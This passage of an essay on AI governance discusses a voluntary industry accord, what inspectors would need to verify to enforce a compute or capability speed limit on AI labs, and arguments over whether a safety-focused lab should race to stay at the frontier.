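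None of these steps limits how much compute a company may buy or use for training, or how quickly it may improve its models. A lab could follow all four and still triple its research compute every year. The accord is also voluntary, though its text allows for turning the steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On the same day, he promised not to limit AI development.

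Amodei called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. Still, the audits might matter for pacing if auditors gained enough access to see which models a lab was training. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, that knowledge makes restraint easier to sustain.

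### What a binding limit would have to verify

A government that wanted to limit the speed of AI development would first have to decide what to measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Capability is close to what people worry about, but inspectors would need a test of it that everyone accepted, and they would have to use that test during training, before the model crossed the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a proposed framework for governing frontier AI on the grounds that no agreed methods exist for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The framework left a government body to develop those methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

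Compute is easier to count, but a limit on a lab's total compute would do little to restrain research if the lab could move chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool, so an inspector would need to know both how many chips there were and what each group was doing. The use can be hard to determine because in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time answering practice questions, and the chips run inference for this just as they do when serving customers. The inspector would need records of each job, including what happened to the answers afterwards.

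Even with a fixed amount of research compute, progress could also speed up as AI agents improved. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling research labour with the same compute raises the pace by about 46 percent, and better agents could have the same effect as hiring more researchers. The government would therefore have to tighten a compute-based speed limit over time or combine it with direct tests of the models.

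Inspectors would also have to look for unannounced models. They would need access to every large data centre, including those a lab rents, and some way to detect work the lab had moved abroad. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do part of this. Their usefulness would depend on whether they could inspect records the lab had not selected for them and publish findings it disliked.

Checking labs in other countries is harder still. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump told reporters he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead. A limit on American labs alone would leave out Moonshot, which is about three months behind them. The limit might slow Moonshot by leaving it less to copy, but Moonshot could still continue its own research.

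### Does a careful lab do more good in front?

Anthropic argues that it should be at the frontier because someone will build powerful AI anyway. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company says "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. By that reasoning, a large cut in Anthropic's compute would hand influence to a less careful rival.

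Amodei says Anthropic influences other labs by publishing safety methods they can adopt. It also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the leading company, which has more power to influence others. It would also work, less strongly, for a lab that was behind.

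Pachocki adds two reasons for working on the most capable models. First, some of the most useful safety methods came from general progress in AI, including reading a model's reasoning, which was impossible until models reasoned in words. Second, the world will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend computer systems against other AI. He considers this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

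Every lab can use all these arguments. If several labs each think they are more careful than the others, each has a reason to hurry so that the others don't get there first, and the result is the race they all fear. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader's releases help followers catch up and convince investors to pay for more compute. Amodei also thinks good choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

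By Gan's figures, when one of his three labs cuts its research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 7 percentage points and the lab's chance of winning falls by about 14. A lab might still race because it believes its victory would be safer than a rival's. On this rough calculation, racing would be the safer choice overall only if the lab's victory were at least about 50 percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than a rival's. That would be a very large difference between companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods. The calculation leaves out a leader's influence on how its rivals behave, which is the benefit Amodei emphasises most, and it relies on Gan's assumption that a full-speed race is 75 percent likely to end in catastrophe.

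The evidence for that influence is mixed. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and by the end of the month its main rivals had signed an accord promising outside audits, which Amodei counts as a similar step. But the accord came after a summer of alarming incidents at several labs, and an auditor who checks a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

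Staying near the front doesn't require maximum speed, though. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and still released one of the best models in the world in September. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. A lab with a lead of several months can use some of it for safety work and keep most of its customers, researchers and influence. A lab level with its rivals has much less room to do this, and is also the lab most tempted by the argument for staying in front.
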